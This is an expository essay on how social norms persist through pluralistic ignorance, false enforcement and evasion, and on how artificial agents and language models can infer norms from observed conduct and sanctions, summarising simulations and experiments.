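The standard example is drinking among American students. *The Emperor's Dilemma* (Centola, Willer and Macy, 2005) describes research by the psychologists Prentice and Miller, who found that students were, on average, less comfortable with alcohol use than they believed other students were. A student at a party can see others drinking and laughing, but she can't see their doubts. She drinks and laughs too, which gives the others more evidence that students approve.

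Other groups also overestimate support for rules that forbid things. Centola and colleagues cite a study of five vegetarian housing cooperatives in which students overestimated support for dietary rules that members enforced in public and broke in private. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a survey of landlords who all said they would rent to an unmarried couple but guessed that only half of other landlords would.

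Such surveys show that people misjudge one another's views, but not whether the misjudgement affects what they do. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, tested whether it does in Saudi Arabia, where few women work outside the home and husbands usually have the final say on whether their wives do. They surveyed 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, in sessions of 30 men from the same area who on average knew half of the others present. Answering anonymously, 87 per cent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The researchers then paid the men to guess how many in their session had agreed, and about three-quarters guessed too low.

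Half of the men, chosen at random, then learned the true number. At the end, each man chose between an online gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching app. Of the men who had not learned the number, 23 per cent chose the app, and the share was nine percentage points higher among those who had. The increase came from men who had underestimated the others' support. Three to five months later, about 16 per cent of the informed men said that their wives had applied for a job outside the home, and about 6 per cent said that their wives had interviewed for one, compared with 6 per cent and 1 per cent of the other men. The sample was too small to show whether more of the wives had found work.

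The men might have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. To check, Bursztyn and colleagues surveyed about 1,500 men across the country and let half of them answer indirectly, by reporting only how many statements on a list they agreed with, not which ones. Some lists included the statement about women working, and the difference in average count between those lists and the others gave the share who agreed with it. That share was 80 per cent, almost the same as the 82 per cent who agreed when asked directly. In this national sample, 92 per cent underestimated how many others agreed.

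*Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a later survey at King Saud University, found largely the same misperception among male and female students, but a markedly different pattern on questions about how women's work affects the family. The word "support" should be read with caution, because a man can agree that women should be allowed to work and still prefer that his own wife stay at home. About two-thirds of the informed men in Riyadh took the gift card, so false beliefs about other men probably explain only part of why so few women work.

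The misperception seems to persist because men rarely discuss the subject. Most respondents in another national survey said they rarely talked about it with male friends and relatives. Those who talked about it often had only small misperceptions.

### Why people enforce rules they dislike

Silence can be a reasonable choice. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for cases where people misrepresent what they want because of how others would react. Ross and Wang (2025) summarise his account in *Modelling conditionally respected social norms*. It involves three kinds of benefit. Intrinsic utility is what a person gains from an outcome, whatever she says about it. Reputational utility depends on how others respond to the opinion she expresses, and expressive utility is the satisfaction of saying what she really thinks. Since one person's words rarely change the outcome,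 she mostly weighs reputation against sincerity when deciding what to say.

Preference falsification often produces pluralistic ignorance, but the two can occur separately. People living under a dictatorship may praise a regime they hate because an informer could be listening, even though they know their neighbours hate it too.

Fear of punishment explains why people obey a rule they dislike, but not why they would punish others for breaking it. Centola and colleagues suggest that people punish others to look sincere. Committed believers despise those who conform only to fit in, so anyone who is merely conforming worries about being found out. Criticising a rule-breaker is an easy way to pass as a believer, and it also adds to the pressure that made the critic conform.

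To see whether a few believers could set this off, they simulated 1,000 agents on a grid, each with eight neighbours. The believers always comply, and they press their neighbours to comply if too many are breaking the rule. The other agents oppose the rule, with convictions of varying strength up to 0.38. The pressure on an agent is the number of neighbours pressing for compliance minus the number pressing for defiance, all divided by eight. An opponent complies if this pressure exceeds her conviction. If it exceeds her conviction by more than 0.125, which represents the burden of enforcing the rule, she also starts pressing others to comply.

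At the start, everyone acts on their real opinion and nobody enforces anything. Suppose three believers live side by side. An opponent next to all three feels a pressure of 3/8, which is enough to turn about two-thirds of opponents into enforcers. Their neighbours then have more enforcers around them, and the rule spreads outward. Eventually compliance is so widespread that the believers can stop enforcing the rule and leave enforcement to its opponents.

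Five believers could start such a cascade when clustered together but not when scattered at random. In a population where everyone observed everyone else, believers had little effect until they made up about a third of it. Ties between distant parts of the grid also made cascades less likely, presumably because each one replaced a tie to a neighbour who would have added to the local pressure. An unpopular norm may therefore be more likely to start in a close-knit neighbourhood than in a well-connected city.

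A simulation can only show that the mechanism would work if people behaved like the agents. Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009), in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, tested for this behaviour in the laboratory. Participants at a wine tasting decided whether to agree with a group verdict they had reason to doubt, and then judged one another's performance. Those who had gone along with the group under pressure publicly criticised a lone dissenter. Participants did the same when evaluating an academic text. A third study found that observers took enforcement as a sign of genuine support. Willer and colleagues note that researchers could make the same mistake and miss many unpopular norms. A norm learner could too. However, criticising a stranger's taste in wine has few consequences, and the experiments don't show how often people go further to enforce a rule they oppose.

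Punishment can also uphold a rule that makes everyone poorer. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites an experiment in which Monash University researchers put 232 students into groups of four. In each of 20 rounds, players could contribute up to 20 units of money to a common pot. In one version, each unit contributed returned only 0.8 units, split equally among the four, so the group did best if nobody contributed. Without punishment, players contributed an average of 0.7 units per round. When they could pay one unit to take three from another player, the average rose to 3.4 units, and most of the punishment fell on those who gave little.

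In a follow-up, 115 people rated contributions in this losing game using Krupka and Weber's method. More than half rated giving nothing as very inappropriate. Among those who saw the record of an earlier game with punishment, those who saw more punishment tended to rate giving nothing more harshly. Seeing punishment may therefore strengthen normative expectations, although this result rests on only 30 people. Most punishers said they punished because they wanted fairness or higher contributions, so the experiment is not evidence that they secretly disliked the rule.

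### Obeying in public and escaping in private

Turnbull's stories about the Ik describe people who avoided situations where they would have to share. People can also stay in the situation and hide the breach, which Bicchieri and Chavez call norm evasion. They give the example of a man who arrives late for scarce tickets wearing a fake bandage so that the queue will let him through. His trick works only if the others still believe in the norm that an injured person deserves to go first.

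*Behaving as Expected* (2010) used an ultimatum game in which proposers could split 10 dollars evenly, keep 8 for themselves, or toss a coin to decide between the two. Responders could see whether the proposer had used the coin in the full-information condition, but not in the limited-information condition. In the private-information condition, responders did not know that the coin was an option, and proposers knew this.

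Bicchieri and Chavez (2013) repeated the experiment in *Norm Manipulation, Norm Evasion* and also asked proposers what they considered fair. With full information, 4 of the 32 proposers chose to take the 8 dollars and 14 used the coin. With private information, only 3 used the coin, since no responder could expect them to. With limited information, 15 took the 8 dollars. Eleven of these said the division was unfair, and on average the group thought that only 21 per cent of responders would consider it fair. Most of them knew the norm and knew that others supported it, but broke it because they could do so unnoticed.

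The proposers who used the coin openly were instead doing what Bicchieri and Chavez call norm manipulation, which is choosing the interpretation of a norm that suits you best. Unlike an evader, who knows she is breaking the norm, a manipulator may honestly believe she is following it. Most of these proposers sincerely thought the coin was fair. With full information, 81 per cent of proposers did, compared with 52 per cent of responders, who stood to lose by it. Proposers also believed that 76 per cent of responders considered the coin fair.

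Hidden breaches damage a norm less than open ones because they don't show people that others have stopped complying. Responders expected about the same share of proposers to take the 8 dollars in all three conditions, even though many more did so when they could hide it. In the calculation above, compliance declines only because people see one another break the rule. If people hide their breaches, empirical expectations can stay high while compliance falls.

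### A model that weighs each influence separately

Alger, Gavrilets and Durkee (2024), in *Proximate and ultimate drivers of norms and norm change*, set out a model that covers all of these influences. A person chooses an action *x*, such as how much to drink or how much to give. With some of the symbols changed for readability, her utility is

*u* = π(*x*, *e*) − *A*₁(*x* − *p*)² − *A*₂(*x* − *n*)² − *A*₃(*x* − *e*)² − *A*₄(*x* − *G*)²

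Here π is her material payoff, *p* is what she personally thinks right, *n* is what she believes others think she should do, *e* is what she expects others to do, and *G* is what an authority prescribes. Each squared term is her discomfort at departing from one of these standards, and the weights *A*₁ to *A*₄ measure how much each discomfort matters to her. The weights stay fixed, but her beliefs and her personal norm can change as she learns.

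If we leave out money and authority, her best choice is a weighted average of the other three standards:

*x* = (*A*₁*p* + *A*₂*n* + *A*₃*e*) ÷ (*A*₁ + *A*₂ + *A*₃)

In an invented example, every student thinks two drinks is the right amount but believes that the others approve of six and will drink six. If students give equal weight to their own view, the approval they perceive and the drinking they expect, each has (2 + 6 + 6) ÷ 3, or about 4.7 drinks. If they then notice how much others really drink, but still believe that the others approve of six, consumption falls and settles at four drinks, which is still twice what any of them thinks right.

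Now suppose they learn that the others also think two is the right amount. Consumption falls from 4 drinks to 2.7 on the next occasion, then to 2.2, and continues towards two. The decline is gradual because each student still expects the others to drink as much as they did last time. Bueno de Mesquita and Shadmehr (2023), in *Social Norms and Social Change*, find a similar delay in a model where people want both to act on their values and to conform. Behaviour changes more slowly than beliefs about what is proper. Better information shortens the delay, and it helps more when people share a goal but are unsure how to achieve it than when they have different values.

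Unlike Bicchieri's definition, the model of Alger and colleagues adds the influences together, so a strong empirical expectation can partly make up for a missing normative one. Bicchieri's conditional follower needs both expectations and may stop complying altogether if either falls below her threshold. Some people in the red-light experiments did have such thresholds. The model's weighted average also changes smoothly, so in this simple form it can't explain why some norms collapse within weeks.

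### Sudden collapse, and when correcting beliefs fails

Kuran's explanation of sudden collapse depends on differences in how much people value sincerity. In a hypothetical village, one person will criticise a rule whatever happens, two more will speak up once two others have, a fourth once three have, and so on. The first critic speaks and nobody joins her. If one of the next two becomes slightly braver and needs only one other critic, she speaks, the other follows, and then so does the rest of the village. Private opinions have barely changed, and an observer would have had little warning. Kuran applied this idea to the fall of the communist governments of Eastern Europe and of the Shah of Iran. Ross and Wang add that an election can set off such a change, because people can vote anonymously for what they would not support in public.

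They contrast this with the slow change typical of pluralistic ignorance. Binge drinking among American students has declined gradually, and so have students' estimates of how common it is, though these are still inaccurate. Change can be faster if a single source that almost everyone notices and trusts corrects the mistake.

Correcting beliefs is less likely to work when people actually enforce the norm. Willer and colleagues compare a norm that rests only on a false belief to a house of cards, which falls when the truth comes out. But if rule-breakers face real punishment, learning that the punishers have private doubts does little to protect them. One version of the simulation by Centola and colleagues had as many committed opponents of the rule as committed believers. The opponents never gave in and always encouraged others to resist, but they couldn't stop the cascade. In this simulation,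 the neighbours would have silenced the child whose laughter breaks the spell in "The Emperor's New Clothes".

Conversion has opposite effects in the two accounts. Kuran thinks that people who profess an opinion for long enough may come to hold it, which makes the status quo more secure because there is no longer a hidden majority against it to discover. In the simulation, the norm collapsed when its false enforcers could become believers. Believers enforced the norm only when they saw enough people breaking it, so they stopped enforcing it once everyone complied. The converts also had weaker convictions than the original believers. Whether conversion protects a norm therefore depends on whether the converts would keep following it without pressure.

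A correction also has to be about the people whose opinions count. In another experiment by Bursztyn and colleagues, a Saudi survey company offered about 300 women a choice between interviewing people by phone from home and doing the same job in shopping malls for more pay. Some of the women first learned that 82 per cent of young married men supported women working outside the home. This raised the share who chose the malls from 18 to about 33 per cent, and the share who turned up for that work from 15 to about 26 per cent. A similar poll of young mothers would probably do little for the new mother in Sierra Leone, because she defers to her mother-in-law and the older women, who do object to colostrum.

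Most of the proposers who secretly took the 8 dollars in the evasion experiment already knew that others would think it unfair, so there was hardly any false belief to correct. Far fewer took it when responders could see what they had done. Where people approve of a rule but often break it, telling them how often it is broken can lead to more violations, as the sign about stolen wood led to more theft. An anti-corruption campaign that announces how many officials take bribes may give each clerk a better excuse to take them too.

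## What can a machine learn about a norm by watching conduct?

An outsider who only recorded what people did would misjudge the norm in many of these cases. She would see clerks take bribes and never learn that they condemn bribery. An AI that learns norms starts out in the same position, and conduct is usually the easiest evidence to collect.

### Two numbers for every norm

Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, adapted the two-part account of norms for robots. They define a norm as an instruction to perform, or not to perform, a type of action in a given context, provided that enough members of a community follow it and demand that others follow it too. The share who follow it is the norm's **prevalence**, and the strength of the demand is its **normative demand**. Many people put milk in their coffee, but this is only a common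 preference because they don't demand it of each other, the way they demand that customers queue.

In these terms, an empirical expectation is a belief about prevalence and a normative expectation is a belief about normative demand. Malle and his co-authors' definition is narrower than Bicchieri's in that it requires actual compliance, whereas hers allows for a norm that nobody currently follows. A robot built to their definition would conclude that an office where everyone takes bribes has no norm against bribery. But it could still record the more useful information that almost nobody refuses bribes and almost everyone disapproves of them.

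Normative demand runs on a scale from 0 (prohibited) through 0.5 (optional) to 1 (prescribed). English has terms for many points in between. "Frowned upon" is weaker than "forbidden", and "suggested" is weaker than "required". In preliminary research, people largely agreed on the order of such terms. These grades matter when norms conflict, because a robot that has to break one of two norms can break the weaker one.

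A robot needs a number for prevalence that is separate from the demand score. Malle and colleagues mention a proposal to express prevalence as a confidence interval around that score, so a norm that people often break would presumably get a wide interval. But a wide interval could also mean that people disagree about the norm, or that the robot has seen too little of them. They also suggest, as a first approximation, that demand rises linearly with prevalence and with other factors, such as how serious the consequences are. They know this can fail, since people may go on demanding something after many have stopped doing it. In the corrupt office, a robot using this approximation would underestimate how much the clerks disapprove of bribery because bribery is common.

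A robot could draw on four kinds of evidence for these estimates:

| Evidence | Example | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Everybody here makes a donation" | Demand, through the choice of words, and sometimes prevalence |
| Conduct | Diners clear their own tables | Prevalence, mainly of things people ought to do |
| Consequences of conduct | Waiting in line costs time and benefits others | Hints that a norm is at work |
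| Approval and disapproval | Someone scolds a queue-jumper | Demand, through the strength of the reaction |

Instruction is the most direct way to learn a norm, but people seldom state their norms aloud or put them on signs. Their conduct is visible all the time, and children readily infer norms from it by the age of two or three.

### Why a queue looks like an ice cream

Malle and his co-authors give the example of a warm day at the beach, when many people stand in line at the ice-cream stand and many people eat ice cream. An observer who counts will find that both behaviours are common, but the counts won't show that only the queue depends on a norm and that nobody minds if a visitor skips the ice cream.

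Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what reward a person could have been pursuing, does not solve the problem by itself. It can infer that people at the beach act as if both queueing and ice cream were rewarding. A robot that copied them would behave acceptably, at least for a while, but the inferred rewards wouldn't show which of the two it could safely give up when short of time. People also walk upright everywhere, but because of their anatomy rather than a norm.

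Prohibitions are even harder to learn, because people who obey them usually do nothing that an observer could record. Nobody sings or juggles in a library, but singing would break a rule, while juggling probably just hasn't occurred to anyone. The better a prohibition works, the fewer violations there are to learn from. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes several methods that search records of past events for things people leave undone and infer likely prohibitions from them, without requiring anyone to enforce the prohibitions first. These methods still need an estimate of what people would have done without the prohibition.

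A learner can also go wrong when different people follow different rules. Suppose pupils must raise a hand before speaking and the teacher need not. If the teacher makes 60 of the 100 remarks in a lesson and every pupil obeys, a learner that treats the class as one community will find that hands were raised before only 40 per cent of remarks. It may conclude that the rule is weak, or that the teacher keeps breaking it. Sorting people into groups fixes this, but leaves fewer observations of each group. It also lets the learner explain away any violation by inventing an exempt group for the violator. If a man pushes to the front of a queue, the learner may be unable to tell whether he is exempt or breaking the rule.

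### Clues that people are following a norm

Malle and his co-authors suggest three clues that people are following a norm. First, they tend to behave uniformly. Customers wait in line in much the same way, for example, but eat their ice creams in many different ways. Second, they often forgo what they would prefer, as customers do when they wait in line instead of ordering as soon as they arrive. Third, their behavior often benefits other people, as tipping and holding doors open do.

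Each clue can mislead. Almost everyone in Pittsburgh wears a coat in winter, but they do so for their own reasons and not because of a norm. A learner that looks for benefits to others would miss harmful norms, such as the rule against feeding colostrum to newborns. And an observer can't tell that people are acting against their own wishes without knowing what they want. The students who drank more than they were comfortable with would have seemed to be drinking because they wanted to.

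Even so, cost is probably the most useful of the three, because a machine can try to compare what a person did with what they would have done if there were no norm. According to Malle and colleagues, no algorithm in 2019 could make full use of such comparisons. That would require a machine to infer people's goals, weigh the costs and benefits for everyone involved, and compare what people did with what they gave up.

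### Separating norms from desires

*Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (Tan and Ong, 2019) proposes that people separate norms from desires by watching several individuals, because desires vary from person to person while a norm applies to everyone in the same situation. A diner who carries her tray to the far end of a cafeteria may just be tidy, but if six unrelated diners do it, a norm becomes a better explanation.

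Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this precise. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 30 per cent of diners return their trays where there is no norm, and 80 per cent do where there is one. A newcomer initially thinks there is a 5 per cent chance of a norm, or odds of 1 to 19. Each returned tray is 80 ÷ 30, or about 2.7, times as likely if the norm exists, so she multiplies her odds by this ratio for each tray. After six different diners have returned their trays, her odds are about 19 to 1, or 95 per cent.

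Now suppose she watches six people eat ice cream on a hot day, which 90 per cent of people would do without a norm and 95 per cent would do with one. Her belief in an ice-cream norm rises only from 5 to 7 per cent. But if she didn't realise how much people like ice cream, and used the figures for trays instead, she would become 95 per cent sure that visitors to the beach had to eat it. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, but her conclusion depends on what she already knows about people's desires.

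Tan and Ong tested whether people reason like this in a study of 200 Americans recruited online. Participants read about one character who leaves a tray on a restaurant table and another who drops paper in the street. They judged how likely it was that a norm against each act existed, and what the characters wanted, before and after learning what happened. Seeing someone break the norm made them less confident that it existed, and an objection from a bystander made them more confident again. Models that included both norms and desires predicted the average judgements well, with correlations between 0.83 and 0.98. A model with norms alone did much worse, with correlations of 0.38 for trays and 0.46 for litter.

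The case for including norms is less clear. In the tray story, a model with desires alone had a correlation of 0.944, the same as the model in which norms affect both what people want and what they do. The desire-only model did worse only in the littering story, with a correlation of 0.77 against 0.93. Many participants were also certain, before they had seen anything, that the norm existed, so the experiment is better evidence about how people revise their belief in a familiar norm than about how they discover a new one.

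Participants also thought that people are more likely to *want* to return a tray if there is a norm of doing so. This is a problem for any learner that detects norms by looking for signs that people are giving something up. Someone who has fully absorbed a norm may no longer feel that she is giving anything up, and her conduct will then look like a personal preference.

### Agents that assume there are rules to find

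In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Tan (2024) built artificial agents that use this kind of reasoning to choose among many possible rules. The agents move around a grid collecting apples. Apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and more slowly when the river is polluted, so someone has to clean it. Three experienced agents follow five rules. One rule forbids taking apples from another agent's land. Another requires agents who look like cleaners to clean the river once it is more than 30 per cent dirty. A newcomer watches them for 300 steps while collecting apples itself. Nobody tells it the rules or punishes anyone for breaking them.

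The newcomer learns as follows:

1. It starts with a list of 68 candidate rules and gives each a 5 per cent chance of being in force. The list contains the five real rules and many others, such as "don't move while facing north".
2. For each candidate, it calculates how an agent who wants apples would probably act if that rule were in force. Agents usually choose the actions worth most to them, and breaking a rule makes an action worth less.
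3. It watches what the other agents do, and raises the probability of the rules that made those actions more likely. It lowers the probability of the rules that made them less likely.
4. Once a rule reaches 95 per cent, the newcomer obeys it.

Step 3 uses Bayes' rule:

new probability of a rule ∝ probability of the observed action if the rule is in force × old probability of the rule

A simplified example shows how this lets a newcomer detect a prohibition that agents obey. In the simulation, taking an apple adds 1 point, breaking a prohibition subtracts 1 point, and the probability of an action is proportional to *e* (about 2.72) raised to the power of its value. Suppose an agent can either take an apple on another agent's land or walk on, which is worth 0. If no rule forbids taking the apple, the agent takes it with probability *e* ÷ (*e* + 1), or 73 per cent, and walks on with probability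 27 per cent. If a rule does forbid it, taking the apple is worth 1 − 1 = 0, so each action has a probability of 50 per cent. Walking on is therefore 50 ÷ 27, or about 1.9, times as likely if the rule exists. Seeing an agent walk on ten times raises the newcomer's belief that the rule exists from 5 to about 96 per cent. These observations are evidence only because the newcomer knows that agents want apples, and it would learn nothing from watching them walk past a stone.

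The newcomer learned most of the real rules within the 300 steps, while earlier systems that learned norms by trial and error needed millions. The main exception was a rule that farmers must pay cleaners in apples. Farmers had to run after a cleaner to pay, and often failed, so the newcomer tended to infer there was no such rule. Its confidence in the rule averaged only 0.4 at the end. People can recognise a duty even when someone tries to fulfil it and fails.

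The newcomer also adopted many rules that nobody had been given. With all five real rules in force, it learned about four of them on average (83 per cent), but it also adopted about nine false ones, so only 32 per cent of the rules it adopted were real. More watching lowered that share, which had been 47 per cent a quarter of the way through.

Some of the false rules were harmless near-duplicates. A rule to clean the river when it is 30 per cent dirty already covers cleaning it at 40 per cent, but the newcomer assessed each rule separately, so it could accept both. Others came from what Oldenburg and Tan call "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions". Regular cleaning kept the river from getting very dirty, and the newcomer sometimes mistook this side effect of the cleaning norm for a separate norm against moving when the river was more than 55 per cent dirty.

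Rules for particular roles were the hardest to pass on. In another experiment, six agents had limited lifespans, and a novice replaced each one that died. A prohibition that applied to everyone survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but the obligations attached to roles died out even when agents lived for 600. A novice cleaner had only one other cleaner to learn from. The agents also reconsidered which rules to follow every ten steps, so they may have abandoned some obligations halfway through.

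### What the assumption supplies

Much of the newcomer's success comes from what its designers gave it. It assumes that a shared set of rules exists and that the other agents are certain of them. Its list of candidate rules includes every real one. It can see everything the others do, and it is told that they want apples. A robot on a real beach would have to work out most of this for itself.

Because the newcomer assumes that the rules are shared, it also cannot tell a rule from a shared preference, which was the question in the ice cream example. If the experienced agents had simply disliked walking on other agents' land, they would have left the same apples alone, and the newcomer would have inferred the same prohibition. The simulation is close to this case, because each experienced agent has a built-in penalty for breaking the rules and none of them enforces the rules on the others.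 The newcomer learns which apples the others leave alone, but not whether they would object if it took one. It forms what Bicchieri calls empirical expectations, and its motive to comply comes from its designers. Oldenburg and Tan acknowledge that they studied how agents learn what the rules are and left out why anyone follows them. They suggest adding sanctions, which could provide evidence of a norm as well as a motive to follow it.

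These agents would also have misread the hunters in Turnbull's stories. The agents assume that others ignore an obligation until something triggers it, so a hunter who goes out alone would look to them like one with no duty to share.

### Finding norms that were not there

The newcomer's false rules had little effect on the experienced agents, who already knew the real ones. The risk is greater when everyone is still learning. *Why are there descriptive norms?* (Muldoon, Lisciandra and Hartmann, 2014) simulated 1,089 people in a square grid, all facing forward, so each could see some of those in front. There was no norm at the start, but everyone was looking for one. Each person either kept the old behaviour or took up a new one, such as wearing brown instead of black.

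Each person begins with some degree of belief that wearing brown is a norm. She assumes that if it is, each of the others will wear brown with probability *c*, and that if it isn't, each will wear black with the same probability. When she sees *n* people, *T* of them in brown, she multiplies her odds that it is a norm by (*c* ÷ (1 − *c*)) raised to the power 2*T* − *n*. She wears brown if her belief passes a threshold, which depends on how responsive she is to social patterns.

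Suppose *c* is 0.7, she starts with a belief of 20 per cent, and she will wear brown if her belief exceeds 30 per cent. She sees six people in brown and three who are not. Her odds rise by a factor of (0.7 ÷ 0.3)³, or 12.7, which raises her belief to 76 per cent. So she wears brown, which gives the people behind her one more piece of evidence.

When people started with a strong enough belief that a norm existed and were responsive enough to what others did, the whole group took up the new behaviour. Their belief was false when the first of them acted on it, but it became true once everyone was wearing brown because the others were, which is a descriptive norm in Bicchieri's sense. When people initially thought a norm very unlikely, or paid little attention to what others did, the behaviour didn't spread.

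The process relies partly on people in the simulation mistakenly treating everyone they see as an independent source of evidence. If Bob wears brown because Alice does, Carol should learn little more from seeing both of them than from seeing Alice alone. But she multiplies her odds by 5.4 instead of about 2.3. The first few people to change therefore have far more influence than anyone realises.

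Muldoon and colleagues also found that false norms spread less easily when people expect strict compliance with real ones, because each person in black is then strong evidence against a norm of wearing brown. But people often break real norms, as drivers do when they speed, so a machine that expects strict compliance will miss some of them, while one that tolerates more violations will mistake more chance patterns for norms.

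The simulation covers only patterns like fashions, in which nobody demands anything of anyone else. However, Oldenburg and Tan found something similar with agents that treat rules as binding. Three learners placed together with no experienced agents converged on a shared set of rules, many of which served no purpose. One of the most common rules forbade moving while facing east. Several robots learning from one another in the same hospital could conceivably do the same, and their consistent behaviour would then look like good evidence that their rules were real. Designers might reduce the risk by having each robot ignore what other robots do, or track who changed their behaviour first.

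### What language models have changed

Malle and his co-authors concluded that observation alone would not teach a robot norms well. They recommended a hybrid approach, in which designers build in the norms that matter for a particular role and the robot then updates them by watching people, taking instruction and asking for advice. They also complained that most learning algorithms of the time could act on what they had learned but not express it as a norm. Such a system couldn't detect a conflict between two norms or explain its choice between them.

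Language models have removed some of these obstacles. They have picked up many familiar norms from text, and they can state a norm in words and follow it. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) placed models in simulated cafés, shops and libraries where everyone was subject to an arbitrary rule and a red X marked anyone who broke it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed its task without a violation in 91 per cent of test episodes when it was told the rule, but in 44 per cent when it had to discover the rule itself. Newer models have since appeared, but the gap suggests that this model's main difficulty was finding the rule.

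The models learned little from watching others. Their beliefs about the rule improved most after their own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after seeing others comply. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly believed that agents must not move within six squares of anyone from another social group. It saw others make 173 such moves without being marked, but changed its mind only when it was marked itself. Oldenburg and Tan's method would have ruled this out much sooner. With the values in the apple example, it lowers the probability of a rule from 95 to under 5 per cent after 16 moves that the rule forbids.

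GPT-5.6 Sol was better at avoiding the opposite error, mistaking a common habit for a rule. Li and colleagues took eight rules it had learned perfectly and gave all the other agents an additional habit unrelated to the rule. The model never made this error, although it performed worse in two of the eight cases. The red marks probably helped, since they showed which conduct mattered. They don't explain why it ignored the 173 moves, because the absence of a mark was also evidence. Most human participants in the same environment said they had relied mainly on watching others, or equally on that and their own violations.

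## What does evidence of approval and punishment add?

Someone watching the queue at the ice-cream stand can't tell from the queue alone whether anyone cares about it. She finds out when a man walks to the front and a woman behind him says, "Excuse me, we're all waiting." Reactions like this, one of the four kinds of evidence that Malle and his co-authors listed, can settle questions that conduct leaves open.

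### What one rebuke is worth

Suppose that nine in ten people at a bus stop let passengers off before they get on. They may have a norm of waiting, or they may wait just because it is hard to squeeze past a crowd coming the other way. Both explanations predict that 90 per cent of people will wait. If an observer updates her odds that there is a norm as the newcomer in the cafeteria did, each person who waits multiplies those odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.9, or 1, so they stay the same no matter how many people she sees wait.

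Now suppose someone pushes his way on. If there is a norm, the chance that another passenger rebukes him is 0.3. If there isn't, it is 0.01, since a passenger might just be in a bad mood.

| What she sees | Probability with a norm | Probability without one | Her odds change by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone waits | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Someone pushes on and draws a rebuke | 0.3 | 0.01 | 30 |
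| Someone pushes on and nobody objects | 0.7 | 0.99 | 0.71 |

(The last two rows give the chance of each reaction once someone has pushed on.)

If she starts with even odds, one rebuke moves her to 30 to 1, or about 97 per cent. Two unpunished violations would instead move her to 1 to 2, or about 33 per cent. It would take about ten unpunished violations to cancel out one rebuke.

These results depend on the two rebuke rates, which an outsider has to guess. If people at this stop snap at each other for no good reason a tenth of the time, a rebuke raises her confidence to only 75 per cent. If they are so reserved that they would object to only one violation in twenty even with a norm, two silences lower her confidence from 50 to about 48 per cent. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* notes that metanorms, the informal rules about how to enforce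 norms, vary substantially across societies. A robot that had learned what silence means in an outspoken city might conclude that almost anything was allowed in a more reserved one.

### Working back from a rebuke

An observer who has seen a rebuke still has to work out what it was for. Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues (2013), in *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies*, designed a procedure for this and tried it in a simulated park, where agents can move, eat and drop litter. Some agents object to litter, and they yell or shake their heads at those who drop it. A newcomer can recognise yelling as a sanction but doesn't know the park's rules. It learns them in four steps:

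1. It records what the agents near it do, and keeps only the recent past, such as the last 20 time steps.
2. When it sees a sanction, it picks out the events that came before. If agent A eats, drops litter and moves away, and agent B then yells at A, all three actions are suspects.
3. It looks for actions that regularly come before sanctions, and treats them as candidate prohibitions.
4. It asks a nearby agent about each candidate, such as "Is it prohibited to litter here?", and adopts the norm if the answer is yes.

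The last step helps to rule out actions that come before rebukes but don't cause them. For example, agents that drop litter have often just eaten, so eating may also come before many of the rebukes. The newcomer could ask for the rules when it arrives, but the list might be long and mostly irrelevant, and the agent it asked might lie. Asking a specific question shortens the list but doesn't prevent lying. The newcomer has to search differently for duties such as tipping, because it has to notice something that a customer *didn't* do.

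The newcomer also rechecks its norms from time to time and drops any that no longer seem to produce sanctions. Savarimuthu and colleagues point out that sanctions may have stopped because nobody is willing to punish violations, or because everyone has accepted the norm and there are no violations to punish. If everyone has accepted it, the newcomer forgets a norm that others still follow, and may have to relearn it after being punished for a violation.

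*A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (Cranefield, Savarimuthu and colleagues, 2015) therefore combines evidence from sanctions with evidence from conduct. Its agents travel through a network of places, and the observer knows which routes they could have taken. A norm might forbid a place, or require agents to visit one place after another. For each possible norm, the observer compares how likely the observed routes and sanctions would be with that norm and with no norm. As at the bus stop, the calculation includes the chance that a violation draws a sanction, and a small chance that someone punishes an agent who broke no norm but violated the punisher's own standards.

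When violations were rare, the observer could then act without breaking any norms at least 70 per cent of the time in societies with many norms, and up to 99 per cent of the time in societies with few. When violations were more common and drew visible sanctions, it found substantially more of the real norms. Like Oldenburg and Tan's newcomer, it had to start with a list of possible norms. *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling* (Cranefield and Dhiman, 2021) replaces the list with a grammar that can generate possible norms, which the learner searches through.

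### Agents that learn whom to punish

These observers look for existing norms, but the agents in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) create norms by punishing one another. In one of the paper's two games, 16 agents plant and eat red, green and blue berries. Each colour grows faster the more of the field it covers, so the group does best if everyone plants the same colour. But half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the other colours, the other half get twice as much from green, and all of them would rather eat than plant. Agents can zap each other, which freezes the target for a while, and a second zap soon afterwards takes away 10 of the target's points. An agent takes on the colour it last planted and tends to turn grey when it eats, so the others can spot free riders.

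All the agents can see a shared record of every time one agent could have zapped another, and whether it did. Each agent uses this record to train a classifier, a neural network that predicts whether the group would punish an agent in a given situation. Each agent gets a bonus for zapping an agent that its classifier predicts the group would punish, and a penalty twice as large for zapping any other agent.

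Groups of these agents earned more on average than groups without the classifier, even after subtracting the points they lost to punishment. On average, one colour came to cover more than half the field. The number of zaps stayed about the same in this game and rose in the other, so the gain must have come from how the agents used them. Which colour won was partly luck, because the classifier magnifies whatever pattern of punishment appears in the agents' early, mostly random play. Some groups settled on blue, which was no agent's favourite.

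Vinitsky and colleagues count it as approval whenever an agent could punish but doesn't. They compare this to driving, where anyone within earshot who isn't honking at you is assumed to approve of what you are doing. This would be a poor assumption about people, who may keep quiet out of politeness or fear. However, training gave the rare punishments as much total weight as the many occasions when agents held back, so a classifier could treat conduct as disapproved of even if most instances went unpunished.

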